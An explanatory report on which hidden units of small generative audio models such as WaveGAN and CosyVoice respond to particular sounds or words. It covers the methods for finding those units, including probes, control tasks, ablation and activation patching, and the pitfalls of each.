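# Which hidden units of small generative audio models respond to particular words or sounds, and what this explains

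## What are the hidden units of a small audio model, and what does it mean for one to fire?

A generative audio model is a neural network that produces sound, such as a spoken digit, a drum hit or a sentence in a chosen voice. The network computes layers of intermediate numbers between its input and its output. Researchers can record these numbers while the model runs, and some of them rise whenever the model produces a certain sound, such as the hiss of an "s". This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

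A unit here is any single number inside a network that an experimenter can record and change, and its activation is its value at one moment. A "small" model has up to about half a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Two quite different kinds of generator are this small, and a unit means something different in each.

### WaveGAN: from random numbers to a second of sound

*Adversarial Audio Synthesis* (Donahue, McAuley and Puckette, 2018) introduced WaveGAN, which turns random numbers into about one second of audio and takes no text as input. It is a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. The discriminator learns to tell real recordings from generated ones, and the generator learns to make that task harder without direct access to the recordings. After training, researchers keep and study only the generator.

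Its input is 100 latent variables, each a number drawn at random between −1 and 1. A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, turns them into 16,384 numbers, arranged as 1,024 channels of 16 time steps each. Five transposed convolutions then lengthen the time axis. Each one inserts zeros between the existing values and slides learned filters, 25 values long, across the result, so its output has four times as many time steps as its input. The number of channels shrinks along the way, to 512 channels of 64 steps, then 256 of 256, 128 of 1,024, 64 of 4,096, and finally a single channel of 16,384. That last channel is the waveform, which lasts 1.024 seconds at 16,000 samples a second.

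The network applies a function called ReLU after every layer but the last, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer uses tanh, which squeezes the waveform into the range from −1 to 1. The layers have roughly 19 million parameters in total, which is tiny by current standards. Donahue and colleagues report that the generator produces an hour of audio in under two seconds, so an experimenter can collect thousands of outputs quickly.

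Much of the later work on units uses this design or a similar one. In *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms*, Beguš and Zhou (2021) studied WaveGAN and ciwGAN, a variant whose training ties some extra inputs to distinct words.

### CosyVoice: from text to speech tokens

A text-to-speech language model works more like a chatbot. The central component of *CosyVoice 2* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters that had already learned to predict text. It reads the sentence to be spoken, then predicts speech tokens one at a time, each based on the text and all the earlier speech tokens.

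A speech token is a discrete code for a short stretch of sound. To make the codes, the developers inserted a bottleneck partway through a speech recogniser. The bottleneck reduces the recogniser's inner vector to a few numbers and rounds each to a whole number between −K and K. Each combination of rounded values has its own index, which is the token. There are 25 tokens per second, so each covers 40 milliseconds.

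The language model passes its tokens to a decoder, which starts from random noise and turns it step by step into a Mel spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each frequency band carries at each moment. The decoder also adds the speaker's timbre. Another network, the vocoder, then converts the spectrogram into a waveform.

*CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) keeps this layout and token rate, with language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. This report counts the smaller model as small, although its decoder adds about 300 million parameters. In this layout, a unit in the language model can affect the sound only by changing which token comes next, whereas every unit in WaveGAN's generator lies on a direct path to the waveform.

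### What there is to find in a word

The English word "spit" contains most of the sounds that matter for this research. It has four phonemes, the sound categories that can distinguish one word from another: /s/, /p/, a short vowel and /t/. Removing the /s/ gives a different word, "pit".

In "spit", the /s/ is a fricative, made by forcing air through a narrow gap, which produces irregular noise. The /p/ and /t/ are stops, in which the mouth closes completely, so there is a brief silence before the release. During the vowel, the vocal folds vibrate and the waveform repeats. The rate of that vibration is F0, which listeners hear as pitch. In adult speech it is usually between 80 and 250 cycles per second. The throat and mouth strengthen certain frequencies above F0, and these resonances are called formants. Their frequencies make the vowel of "spit" sound different from the vowel of "spat",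 even when both words have the same pitch.

Beguš and Zhou chose vowels, fricatives and stops because they correspond to three patterns that are easy to recognise in a waveform: periodic vibration, noise and silence. They also point out that a phoneme is more abstract than a sound. English speakers release a puff of air after the /p/ of "pit" but not after the /p/ of "spit", yet they treat both as one phoneme. A unit whose activation rises for the /p/ in only one of these words may be responding to the puff of air rather than the phoneme.

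### The kinds of unit

| Unit | Where it sits | How many | How often it takes a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent variable | WaveGAN's input | 100 | Once per output |
| Feature map | WaveGAN's four inner convolutional layers | 960 in all | 64 to 4,096 times per output, depending on the layer |
| Neuron | Any layer, just after its nonlinear function | Depends on the layer | Once per time step or token |
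| Residual-stream coordinate | Between the layers of the text-to-speech language model | 896 | Once per token, at each layer |
| SAE feature | A second network, trained on the first one's activations | 16,384 in the study by Koriagin and colleagues | Once per token, and usually zero |

A feature map is the series of values that one channel of a convolutional layer produces over time. Because the layer reuses the same filter at every step, the feature map is a record of one neuron's output across the whole second.

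CosyVoice's language model is a transformer, a network that keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, for each token in the sequence. In CosyVoice 3's language model this vector has 896 coordinates (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*). Every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Part of each layer is a block of neurons, which reads from the stream, applies a nonlinear function and writes its output back. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose output can be slightly negative, down to about −0.17.

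### Why a neuron invites a label and a residual-stream coordinate does not

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains why a single coordinate, such as number 17 of the 896, may not stand for anything.

A layer reads the stream's vector, *x*, by multiplying it by a matrix, *W*. Suppose we rotate the whole stream, so that *x* becomes *Rx*, and change the reading matrix to *WRᵀ*, where *Rᵀ* is the reverse rotation. The layer now computes *WRᵀRx*, which equals *Wx*, as before. If we also apply the rotation *R* to every matrix that writes to the stream, the model's output stays the same for every input, but coordinate 17 is now a mixture of all the old coordinates. Because the model behaves the same with either set of axes, the stream has no "privileged basis".

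Neurons are different because ReLU and GELU act on each coordinate separately. Take a layer with two neurons whose values are (1, −1). ReLU turns them into (1, 0), and a rotation by 45 degrees then gives about (0.71, 0.71). In the opposite order, the rotation gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the results differ, rotating these axes changes what the network computes. This can lead training to line up useful properties with individual neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. For this reason, Sadov began with the neurons after GELU when studying a speech recogniser in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*.

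According to *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, the argument holds exactly for models with a standard normalisation step called RMSNorm only if the same rotation is applied to the input embeddings, every layer and the output stage. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) adds that a separate normalisation gain for each channel can restore some significance to the axes.

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea by rotating a text model of 200 million parameters whose normalisation step treated all directions alike, and its performance barely changed. They also found that coordinates are less interchangeable in practice than the theory suggests. In a typical layer of their ordinary model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. They tentatively attributed these values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts each parameter on its own scale. A coordinate can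 therefore have unusually large values in a recording without representing anything.

A more practical problem is that labels may not carry over when a model is retrained. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small text model, and found that their residual streams differed by what looked like a random rotation. A label for coordinate 17 in one copy would therefore mean nothing in another. These tests all used text models, but the argument is about the transformer design, and the language model in CosyVoice began as a text model.

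WaveGAN's latent variables fall between the residual stream and ReLU neurons. The first operation on them is linear, as in the residual stream. But training draws each variable separately from the range −1 to 1, so the possible inputs fill a cube, which does not look the same after every rotation. This gives us a reason to study the variables individually, though a weaker one than ReLU gives for neurons.

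### When one neuron does several jobs

A neuron that fits one label well may also fit others. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron in a text model that responds to city names, date formats and programming terms.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by letting them overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed this idea in very small networks. The overlap does little harm when few features are active at once, and speech seems to meet this condition fairly well, since a speaker mostly produces one phoneme at a time. Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's hypotheses.

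A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network meant to undo the overlap. It learns to represent the first network's activations with a few entries from a large dictionary, and then to rebuild the original activations from those entries. The SAE that Koriagin and colleagues trained on CosyVoice 3 has 16,384 entries and uses an average of 50 per token. Each entry, or SAE feature, corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. This direction need not line up with any coordinate, so the method suits the residual stream, where single coordinates are poor candidates for labels. SAE features belong to the second network and are not neurons of the speech model, and another training run may produce a different dictionary.

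### What counts as firing

A unit fires when its activation passes a stated threshold at a stated time. A claim such as "this neuron fires for /s/" can therefore be true at one threshold and false at another.

For a neuron after ReLU, zero is the obvious threshold, but it may be too low to be useful, since a neuron can be slightly above zero for much of an utterance. GELU has no clean cut-off. The SAE in CosyVoice 3 sets all but the strongest entries to zero, which gives it a built-in cut-off. Where the choice is arbitrary, it helps to try several thresholds. Elhage and colleagues counted a coordinate as extreme when its absolute value exceeded 6, and found similar results with a wide range of other thresholds.

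It is also easy to misread how much time a unit's activity covers. Each step in WaveGAN's first convolutional layer nominally covers 16 milliseconds. But later filters spread its influence, and tracing these filters to the output shows that a single value in that layer can shape about 128 milliseconds of sound, long enough for a consonant and part of the following vowel. A value in the last inner layer shapes less than 2 milliseconds. CosyVoice's tokens each cover 40 milliseconds, and Koriagin and colleagues note that their method cannot locate the start of a sound more precisely than that.

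Some regular activity is unrelated to speech. Donahue and colleagues set WaveGAN's parameters at random 1,000 times, without training, and fed single impulses into its first convolutional layer. The average response had sharp peaks at 250 hertz, 1 kilohertz and 4 kilohertz, which come from the repeated stretching of the time axis. The lowest peak is within the range of a human voice, so activity that repeats at that rate is weak evidence that a unit encodes pitch.

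### Generators can be set, but their output has to be labelled

With a speech recogniser, an experimenter can change only the input recording, which Beguš and Zhou see as one of the main difficulties in interpreting such models. With WaveGAN, an experimenter can change one latent variable, hold the other 99 constant and observe the effect at every layer. The experimenter can even set the variable far outside the range used in training.

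Nobody knows in advance what the generator will produce, so someone has to listen to the output, or run a classifier on it, before asking which units fired for the word "seven". Donahue and colleagues asked listeners to label spoken digits produced by WaveGAN. The listeners agreed with a classifier trained to recognise digits on 58 percent of them, where guessing would give 10 percent. On real recordings, listeners were right 95 percent of the time. Any study that relies on a single listener or classifier will include that labeller's mistakes, and a unit may look unselective because the labels are wrong.

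Text-to-speech models make part of the labelling easier, because the input text is a fairly reliable guide to the words spoken. On one English test, Du and colleagues measured a word error rate of about 2 percent for the smaller CosyVoice 3 model, close to the rate for human recordings. The text does not show when each phoneme begins or whether the voice sounds breathy or amused, so those labels still have to come from the audio.

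The English error rates come from Whisper, a family of models that several later sections use for comparison. Whisper turns speech into text and does not generate audio. Sadov says the models range from 39 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so the smallest are similar in size to the generators described above. A neuron in Whisper that fires for /m/ is responding to a sound already in the recording, while a neuron in a generator that fires at the same point may be helping to produce that sound.

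## How do researchers find the units that respond to a word or a sound?

Researchers start with speech in which they know what sound occurs at each moment. They run the model, save every unit's activation at every step, and match these values to the sounds. They then score and rank the units by how closely their activity follows a particular sound, such as the /s/ in words like "spit". They score the top units again on speech they didn't use to choose them, because a search through thousands of units always turns up some that match by luck.

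Researchers developed most of these methods on models that take speech or text as input. The methods also work on audio generators, with some changes that mostly concern timing.

### Matching activations to sounds

Researchers usually time phonemes with forced alignment, in which a speech recogniser uses a recording and its transcript to estimate where each phoneme begins and ends.

Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała used this method in an early study of phonemes inside a network, *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech* (2017). Their model was a recurrent network, which reads sound step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. It had learned to match photographs with spoken descriptions, without any phoneme labels. They used a tool called Gentle to align the recordings and dropped the few utterances where it failed. Then they cut each layer's activations into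 one piece per phoneme and averaged each piece over time.

Averaging a unit's activation over a whole phoneme is convenient but hides brief events. A unit that fires only at the release of a /p/ will have a modest average over the whole consonant. Researchers can instead score short, equal time steps called frames, which preserves the timing. But neighbouring frames of one phoneme are nearly identical, so a thousand frames from a hundred /s/ sounds are closer to a hundred pieces of evidence than to a thousand.

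With a text-to-speech model, the input text can serve as the transcript, but an aligner generally assumes that the transcript is right. If the model skips a phoneme, the aligner may still assign a stretch of sound to that phoneme. For WaveGAN, someone has to transcribe the output by ear.

### Why a text-to-speech model needs a time lag

An autoregressive model, like the one in CosyVoice, predicts tokens one at a time. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) explains that a transformer's output at the last token is the probabilities for the next one. The activations at token 20 therefore help to choose token 21. To find units that help produce a sound, researchers should compare the activations at each step with the label of the following token.

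Suppose an /s/ lasts 120 milliseconds in CosyVoice, so that it fills tokens 21, 22 and 23. The model generates these tokens at steps 20, 21 and 22. At step 20 it has not received any of the /s/ as input, so a unit that fires there may help start the sound. At step 23 it has received the whole /s/ and is generating the next phoneme. A unit that fires from step 21 to step 23 therefore seems to respond to the sound already generated.

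Activity at steps 21 and 22 doesn't distinguish these two cases, because the current token and the next are both part of the /s/. The edges of phonemes are therefore the most informative. Even a unit that fires at step 20 might be responding to the letter "s" in the text, which the model has had from the start.

WaveGAN needs no such lag, since it computes the whole second of sound at once.

### Replaying a recording or letting the model speak

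In replay, also called teacher forcing, the experimenter feeds the model the tokens of a real recording instead of its own output. The model then computes its activations as if it had generated those tokens itself. This resembles the training of autoregressive models, which also uses existing sequences, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes.

Replay lets researchers use exactly the same speech for every version of a model and label it only once. In free generation, each token the model picks becomes its next input. Two runs of the same sentence can differ in pace and pitch, so each run needs its own labels.

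The drawback of replay is that a recording may contain sounds the model would rarely have produced. If the model was about to produce a /t/ and the recording continues with an /s/, the activations just before the /s/ may reflect the /t/. The experimenter can check how much probability the model gave each recorded token and analyse the unlikely ones separately. Units found in replay are also worth confirming with free generation, where every sound comes from the model. WaveGAN doesn't accept recordings as input, so it allows only free generation.

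### How often a unit fires for a sound, and how often it fires otherwise

The simplest score is activation probability, the share of /s/ frames in which a unit fires. On its own, it can be very misleading. Suppose 500 of 10,000 speech frames contain /s/, and units A and B each fire in 60 percent of those 500. The two units get the same score, even though B fires much more often overall.

| Invented example | Unit A | Unit B |
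|---|---|---|
| /s/ frames in which it fires | 300 of 500 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| All frames in which it fires | 500 (5%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Share of its firings that are /s/ | 60% | 15% |
| Firing rate outside /s/ | 2.1% | 17.9% |

Both units have the same activation probability for /s/, but only unit A's activation is a good sign that an /s/ is present. Unit B is still somewhat associated with /s/, since 15 percent is three times the share of /s/ in the speech. It may respond to noisy sounds in general, including /f/ and "sh".

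To compare a unit across many categories at once, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, used entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. They took the share of clips in each class for which a neuron's activation was above zero, then rescaled these shares so that they added up to 1. Writing the rescaled share for class *c* as *p(c)*, the score is

−Σ *p(c)* log *p(c)*.

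A neuron's entropy score is 0 if it fires for only one class and log 50, or about 3.9, if it fires equally often for 50 classes. Because of the rescaling, the score doesn't reflect how often the neuron fires, so one that responds to 1 percent of coughs and nothing else also scores 0. Kawamura and colleagues therefore first removed the 5 percent of neurons with the least activity. They then kept those with the lowest 1 or 2 percent of entropy scores, and from these they selected the neurons most likely to fire for a particular class.

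Researchers applied the method to an audio encoder with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, trained without labels. It had specialised neurons for nearly every class in eight collections of speech, music and everyday sounds, averaging about 102 per class. A network of the same design trained on labelled sounds had specialised neurons for 87 percent of the classes, with about 55 per class. A percentile cut-off always selects some neurons, even in a network with no specialised ones, so the difference between the networks is more informative than either count.

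The labels may also be too specific. The neurons for "cough" in one collection overlapped more with the neurons for "dog" in a second collection than with that collection's neurons for "coughing". Kawamura and colleagues suggest that some coughs and barks sound alike, so these neurons may respond to a type of noise. When they switched off 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech, accuracy fell for both emotions. Switching off 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. But when they switched off 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz, the clearest change was better accuracy for country and pop.

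### Why some matches are luck

A large search produces many false matches. Testing 1,000 units against 40 phonemes takes 40,000 comparisons. If each comparison has a 1 percent chance of a false match, we should expect about 400 matches even if none of the units responds to any phoneme.

If the matches were pure luck, testing the same 400 units on new speech should leave only about four. Alternatively, the experimenter can set a stricter limit from the start by dividing the 1 percent error rate by the 40,000 comparisons. This gives a limit of one in four million for each comparison and keeps the expected number of false matches in the whole search at 0.01, but it is strict enough to miss some real units. The calculation also depends on the 1 percent being accurate, which it won't be if the experimenter treats neighbouring frames as independent evidence.

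Testing a unit on new speech protects only against chance matches. If one speaker with an unusually loud /s/ reads both sets of sentences, a unit that responds to loudness can appear to respond to /s/ in both. Holding back whole speakers and whole words for testing is therefore better than holding back random frames.

### Listening to the strongest examples

An experimenter can also sort the recordings by a unit's activation and listen to the top ones. This can reveal something no one had thought to label, such as a breath or a click. But the top ten clips out of 10,000 are only 0.1 percent of the data. A unit might reach its highest values during /s/ but be active mostly during other sounds, at lower values.

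*AND* (Audio Network Dissection; Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) automated this listening for models that classify everyday sounds. One AI model captioned every clip. For each neuron, a language model then summarised what the captions of the most strongly activating clips had in common, and did the same for the most weakly activating clips. The system deleted any point that appeared in both summaries. If all the recordings are clean, for instance, "clear sound" describes both groups of clips, so it doesn't show what the neuron responds to.

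Wu and colleagues also tried a method that picks a neuron's label from a fixed list. It compares the neuron's activations on all the clips with how well each caption fits each label. They tested it on the final layer, where every neuron has a known class. The label was correct for 100 percent of the neurons in one model, but for 76 and 58 percent in two others.

Inner neurons have no known correct description to check against, so the researchers themselves rated the summaries describing 120 of them, after small trials with crowd workers gave poor results. The average score was 3.49 out of 5, which is moderate support for the summaries, but the researchers were judging their own system.

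They then removed every neuron whose summary mentioned a given sound, which in one model meant about 2,800 neurons on average. The model's confidence score fell by 10.7 for that sound and by 6.8 for other sounds. Removing 3,000 random neurons lowered both scores by about 13.5. The labels therefore identified neurons with some special relevance to the sound, but removing them also lowered the model's confidence for other sounds. In a model whose inner layers were trained without labels, the drops for the target sound and for other sounds differed by only 0.1. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) later applied a similar captioning method to SAE features.

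### Reading phonemes with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from a model's activations. Alishahi and colleagues trained one to identify phonemes, using two thirds of 5,000 utterances for training and the rest for testing. Always guessing the most common phoneme would have given an error rate of 89 percent. The probe's error rate was much lower, especially for the lowest two of the network's five recurrent layers, and it could still identify phonemes fairly well from the top layer.

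A probe's success does not by itself show that the network had learned phonemes. In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) ran probes on networks with random, untrained weights. In a later recurrent network that also matched speech with images, a probe could read phonemes from single time steps almost as well before training as after it. They suggest that a recurrent network mixes each moment with the ones before it, which can make phonemes easier to separate even if the network has learned nothing.

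Training made a clear difference in a transformer that recognised speech, and in the recurrent networks when the researchers combined the activations over a whole utterance. They recommend always including an untrained network as a baseline. With a text-to-speech model, this only requires replaying the same recordings through an untrained copy. But an untrained WaveGAN produces no recognisable speech, so there would be no phonemes to label.

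### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "spit" might always have label 17. They trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels have nothing to do with language, a high score suggests the probe can memorise words.

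The real task was to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of a text model called ELMo.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer also learns arbitrary labels very well, so its 97.3 percent is weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on arbitrary labels "selectivity". The term describes the probe, not how strongly a unit prefers one category. Barez and colleagues point out that when the difference is small, we cannot tell what the probe has used, and the property may still be present.

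When a control task is used to check a phoneme probe, the random labels should go to items larger than phonemes, such as whole words. If every /s/ had the random label 17 and every /m/ the label 4, the probe could solve the control task by recognising phonemes, which is the ability under test.

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe predicted the random word labels of a control task with 74 percent accuracy. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. A model's activations usually show which word is present, and this is enough to look up an arbitrary label. It is therefore safer to use control tasks together with an untrained network than to rely on either alone.

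### Ranking units by a probe's weights

A linear probe multiplies each unit's activation by a weight and adds up the results. The size of a unit's weight can be a misleading measure of its importance. If two units carry the same signal, the probe can give all the weight to one of them and none to the other. The weight also depends on the scale of the activations, so a unit with values between 0 and 0.1 needs ten times the weight of a unit with values between 0 and 1 to have the same effect.

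Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared rankings of the 768 coordinates in each layer they studied in multilingual BERT, a text model. The rankings were for grammatical properties such as tense and gender, across 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In slightly under half of these combinations, the top-ranked coordinates gave the best results and the bottom-ranked ones the worst, as they should. In the rest, one type of probe did better with a random or even reversed ranking than another type did with its own best ranking. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor test of the ranking, because a strong probe can make up for badly chosen units.

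They also tried a ranking that needs no probe. For a property with two values, they averaged each coordinate's activation for each value and sorted the coordinates by the difference. This ranking was usually worse for reading the property, but it was usually the best for changing the model's predictions in the intended way when the researchers shifted the chosen coordinates towards the other value. So the units that best reveal a property are not always the units that the model uses. For speech, the difference between a unit's average activation during /s/ and during other sounds is an easy place to start, provided the experimenter allows for the unit's normal range.

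### Property neurons in speech encoders

*Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports an unusually complete version of this search, mainly in MelHuBERT, a transformer trained on 960 hours of unlabelled English speech. Models of this kind turn speech into vectors that other systems can use, but don't generate sound.

Each feedforward block in MelHuBERT has 3,072 neurons. These neurons use GELU, which has no natural cut-off for firing, so Lin and colleagues ranked them in every frame by the absolute value of their activation and counted the top 1 percent, about 31 neurons, as active. They linked a neuron to a phone, or individual speech sound, if the neuron was active in more than 1 percent of that phone's frames.

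They then looked for neurons that followed a broader property:

- **Phones:** 15 vowels, 15 voiced consonants such as /m/, and 9 unvoiced consonants such as /s/.
- **Gender:** male and female speakers.
- **Pitch:** below 129 hertz, from 129 to 180 hertz, and above 180 hertz, leaving out the unvoiced consonants.

A neuron qualified for a group if it was linked to at least 80 percent of the phones in that group. For gender and pitch, the researchers counted the links separately for each kind of speaker or pitch range. They removed any neuron that also qualified for another group of the same property. The remaining neurons from all the groups are the "property neurons".

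The 1 percent threshold is very low. If every neuron were active at random in 1 percent of frames, about half would pass it for any given phone. The 80 percent rule would remove most of these, but if the phones are independent, around 1.8 percent of all neurons would still pass for at least 12 of the 15 vowels. That would be about 54 neurons per layer, before removing the ones that also qualify for another group. The evidence for property neurons therefore has to come mostly from experiments that change the network.

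Lin and colleagues did this with a version of MelHuBERT that they had trained further to identify speakers. They set the output weights of the neurons associated with one gender to zero, so these neurons could no longer affect later layers.

| Neurons removed | Rise in errors for male speakers | Rise in errors for female speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Male group | 22.4 points | 2.2 points |
| Female group | 4.1 points | 18.6 points |

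The damage mostly affected the expected gender, which is much better evidence than activity alone. The test didn't include a comparison with damage to an equal number of random neurons, although random damage would be unlikely to produce such opposite results.

The researchers also tried pruning, which makes a network smaller by permanently removing neurons. They removed about 80 percent of MelHuBERT's feedforward neurons and then continued training it. Keeping the property neurons preserved more of the model's ability to recognise phones, identify speakers and reconstruct pitch than keeping the neurons with the largest weights. Protecting the relevant property neurons also helped when they pruned models for a single task until about 5 percent of the neurons remained. These results show that the property neurons are useful to keep, but not that each one is labelled correctly. A follow-up,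 *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2025), used clusters found without labels to choose neurons related to speakers. Protecting those neurons during pruning again preserved much of the model's performance on a speaker task.

Some neurons were grouped under more than one property, especially gender and pitch. Since women's voices are higher on average, a neuron in the female group may simply respond to high pitch. Researchers could test this by playing the model low-pitched female voices and high-pitched male voices.

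### Is it the word, or something that comes with it?

If a unit in a text-to-speech model activates whenever the model says "spit", it might be responding to the word itself, one of its sounds, its loudness, its place in the sentence or the voice. Researchers can test each possibility by changing one thing at a time.

| What the unit may respond to | Useful comparison | Result that would support this explanation |
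|---|---|---|
| The /s/ | "Pit", "sun" | Fires for "sun" but not for "pit" |
| The opening sounds | "Spin" and the nonword "spib" | Fires for both |
| The four phonemes in any order | "Tips" | Fires for "tips" |
| Loudness | Quiet "spit", loud "map" | Fires for the loud "map" but not for the quiet "spit" |
| Position | "Spit" at the start and end of a sentence | Fires in only one place, and for other words there |
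| Speaker | "Spit" and other words in several voices | Fires for most words in one voice |

Researchers can compare a unit's responses to minimal pairs, which are words that differ in one phoneme, such as "spit" and "pit". Nonwords such as "spib" are also useful because they contain familiar sounds, but the model is unlikely to have learned them as words. A unit that activates for "spit" in every voice and position, but for none of the comparison words, is probably a word unit. In a text-to-speech model, it might still be responding to the spelling. Researchers can test for this with "write" and "right", which sound the same but are spelled differently.

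Alishahi and colleagues used minimal pairs to test whole layers. In one of their 34,288 examples, they tested whether the representation of "my" was closer to that of "me", which shares its /m/, than to that of "be", which shares neither of its sounds. Guessing would be right half the time. The correct word was closer in 72 percent of cases for the sound features that went into the network, 84 percent for the second recurrent layer, and only 67 percent for the final vector, which represents the whole utterance.

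They also used 25 pairs of synonyms, which sound different but mean the same thing. A classifier could easily tell from the recurrent layers which of two synonyms an utterance contained, but it made many more mistakes with the final vector. Synonyms could also test a single unit, because a unit that responds to meaning should fire for both words.

Position is harder to rule out by choosing words, because some sounds are more common at the ends of words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addressed a similar problem in text models, where a probe could do well just by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning a state was. The researchers shuffled the correct labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The original probes did better than these controls in all 50 cases, so they had detected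 more than position. For speech, an experimenter could shuffle the /s/ labels among frames at the same point in a word. If a unit's score barely changes, the unit is probably responding to position.

Experimenters also need to control for loudness and voice. They can compare /s/ with other sounds of equal loudness, separately for each speaker. This is fairly easy with a text-to-speech model, because they can keep the text the same and change the voice. With WaveGAN, they have to generate many outputs and search them for suitable pairs.

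## How can one test whether a unit helps to produce the sound?

A unit that fires for /s/ regardless of loudness, speaker and position in the word may still contribute nothing to the /s/ we hear. To test whether it contributes, an experimenter has to change the unit's activation while the model generates speech and check whether the sound changes too.

### Why a unit can follow a sound without helping to make it

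A unit affects the output only through the weights that connect it to later layers. If those weights are close to zero, removing the unit will barely change the waveform, even if it fires for every /s/. Two units may also have identical recorded activations while later layers use only one of them.

A text-to-speech model has to track its position in the text, and a unit that fires for /s/ may help with that rather than with making the sound. For example, a unit that fires after the /s/ of "spit" may help the model move on to the /p/. Without that unit, the model might repeat the /s/ or skip a sound, but it could still produce the hiss.

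### Removing a unit's contribution

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a value that carries no information about the sound, most simply zero. Zero is an ordinary value for a ReLU neuron, which outputs it whenever the neuron isn't firing. But a residual-stream coordinate might stay near 5 for a whole utterance, and setting it to zero would give later layers an input unlike anything in training. That input might degrade the speech even if the coordinate had nothing to do with /s/. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for interpreting models that rate text, warns that zero ablation is especially prone to this problem.

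Setting the unit to its average activation removes only the variation in its contribution, but this can do more damage than setting it to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found this in image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. One possible reason is that a ReLU unit that rarely fires has an average slightly above zero, so fixing it at that value leaves it slightly on all the time. For an /s/ unit, that could add a trace of /s/ to every vowel.

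The experimenter can also replace the unit's value with one it took during an unrelated utterance, which guarantees a value that the unit really takes. The result depends on which utterance supplied the value. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used values from 15 other prompts when they ablated parts of a text model, and averaged the effects because they varied a lot from one prompt to the next.

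An experimenter can ablate a WaveGAN feature map for the whole second of audio or only at the time steps that shape the /s/. The result of the shorter ablation is easier to interpret because the rest of the word is unchanged.

### Driving a unit

An experimenter can also increase a unit's activation. If this turns "pit" into "spit", the unit can help produce an /s/. In *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of changing a neuron's activation, *g*, with a strength α that the experimenter chooses.

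| Intervention | New activation | If the neuron was at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | (1 + α)*g* | It stays at zero |
| Adding | *g* + α | It rises to α |
| Clamping from below | max(*g*, α) | It rises to α |
| Switching off | 0 | It stays at zero |

The tested models have roughly 7 billion parameters, far more than the small generators, and can repeat a spoken sentence with a different emotion. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, adding to the neurons' activations or clamping them strengthened some emotions but not others, and scaling them worked best. Switching off the neurons for an emotion made the model worse at expressing it.

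Scaling may have worked better because it preserves the unit's timing, whereas adding and clamping also turn the unit on during sounds for which it is normally inactive. But scaling can't turn "pit" into "spit" if the /s/ unit is at zero throughout "pit", so that test requires adding or clamping.

### Copying an activation between paired utterances

Activation patching uses two utterances that differ in one respect, such as "sit" and "fit". The experimenter runs the model on both, then runs "fit" again with one unit's activation copied from "sit". If the new output begins with an /s/, the copied activation was enough to change the sound. Copying the unit's activation from "fit" into the "sit" run tests whether the model still produces the /s/ without the unit's usual value.

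"Spit" and "pit" are harder to compare because the extra /s/ shifts every sound after it. In WaveGAN, an experimenter can look for two outputs that share 99 of their 100 latent variables and differ in one sound.

The usual score is the share of the original difference that the patch restores:

(patched − original) / (source − original).

Suppose the high-frequency energy of the first sound is 10 in "fit" and 30 in "sit". If patching "fit" raises the energy to 25, the score is (25 − 10)/(30 − 10), or 75 percent.

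In *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied this to IndexTTS2, a text-to-speech model that copies the emotion of a reference recording. They generated each sentence twice in the same voice, once with a neutral reference and once with an emotional one. Then they copied the outputs of 23 to 27 components per emotion from the emotional run to the neutral one. The components were attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and whole blocks of neurons, so the study didn't test single neurons.

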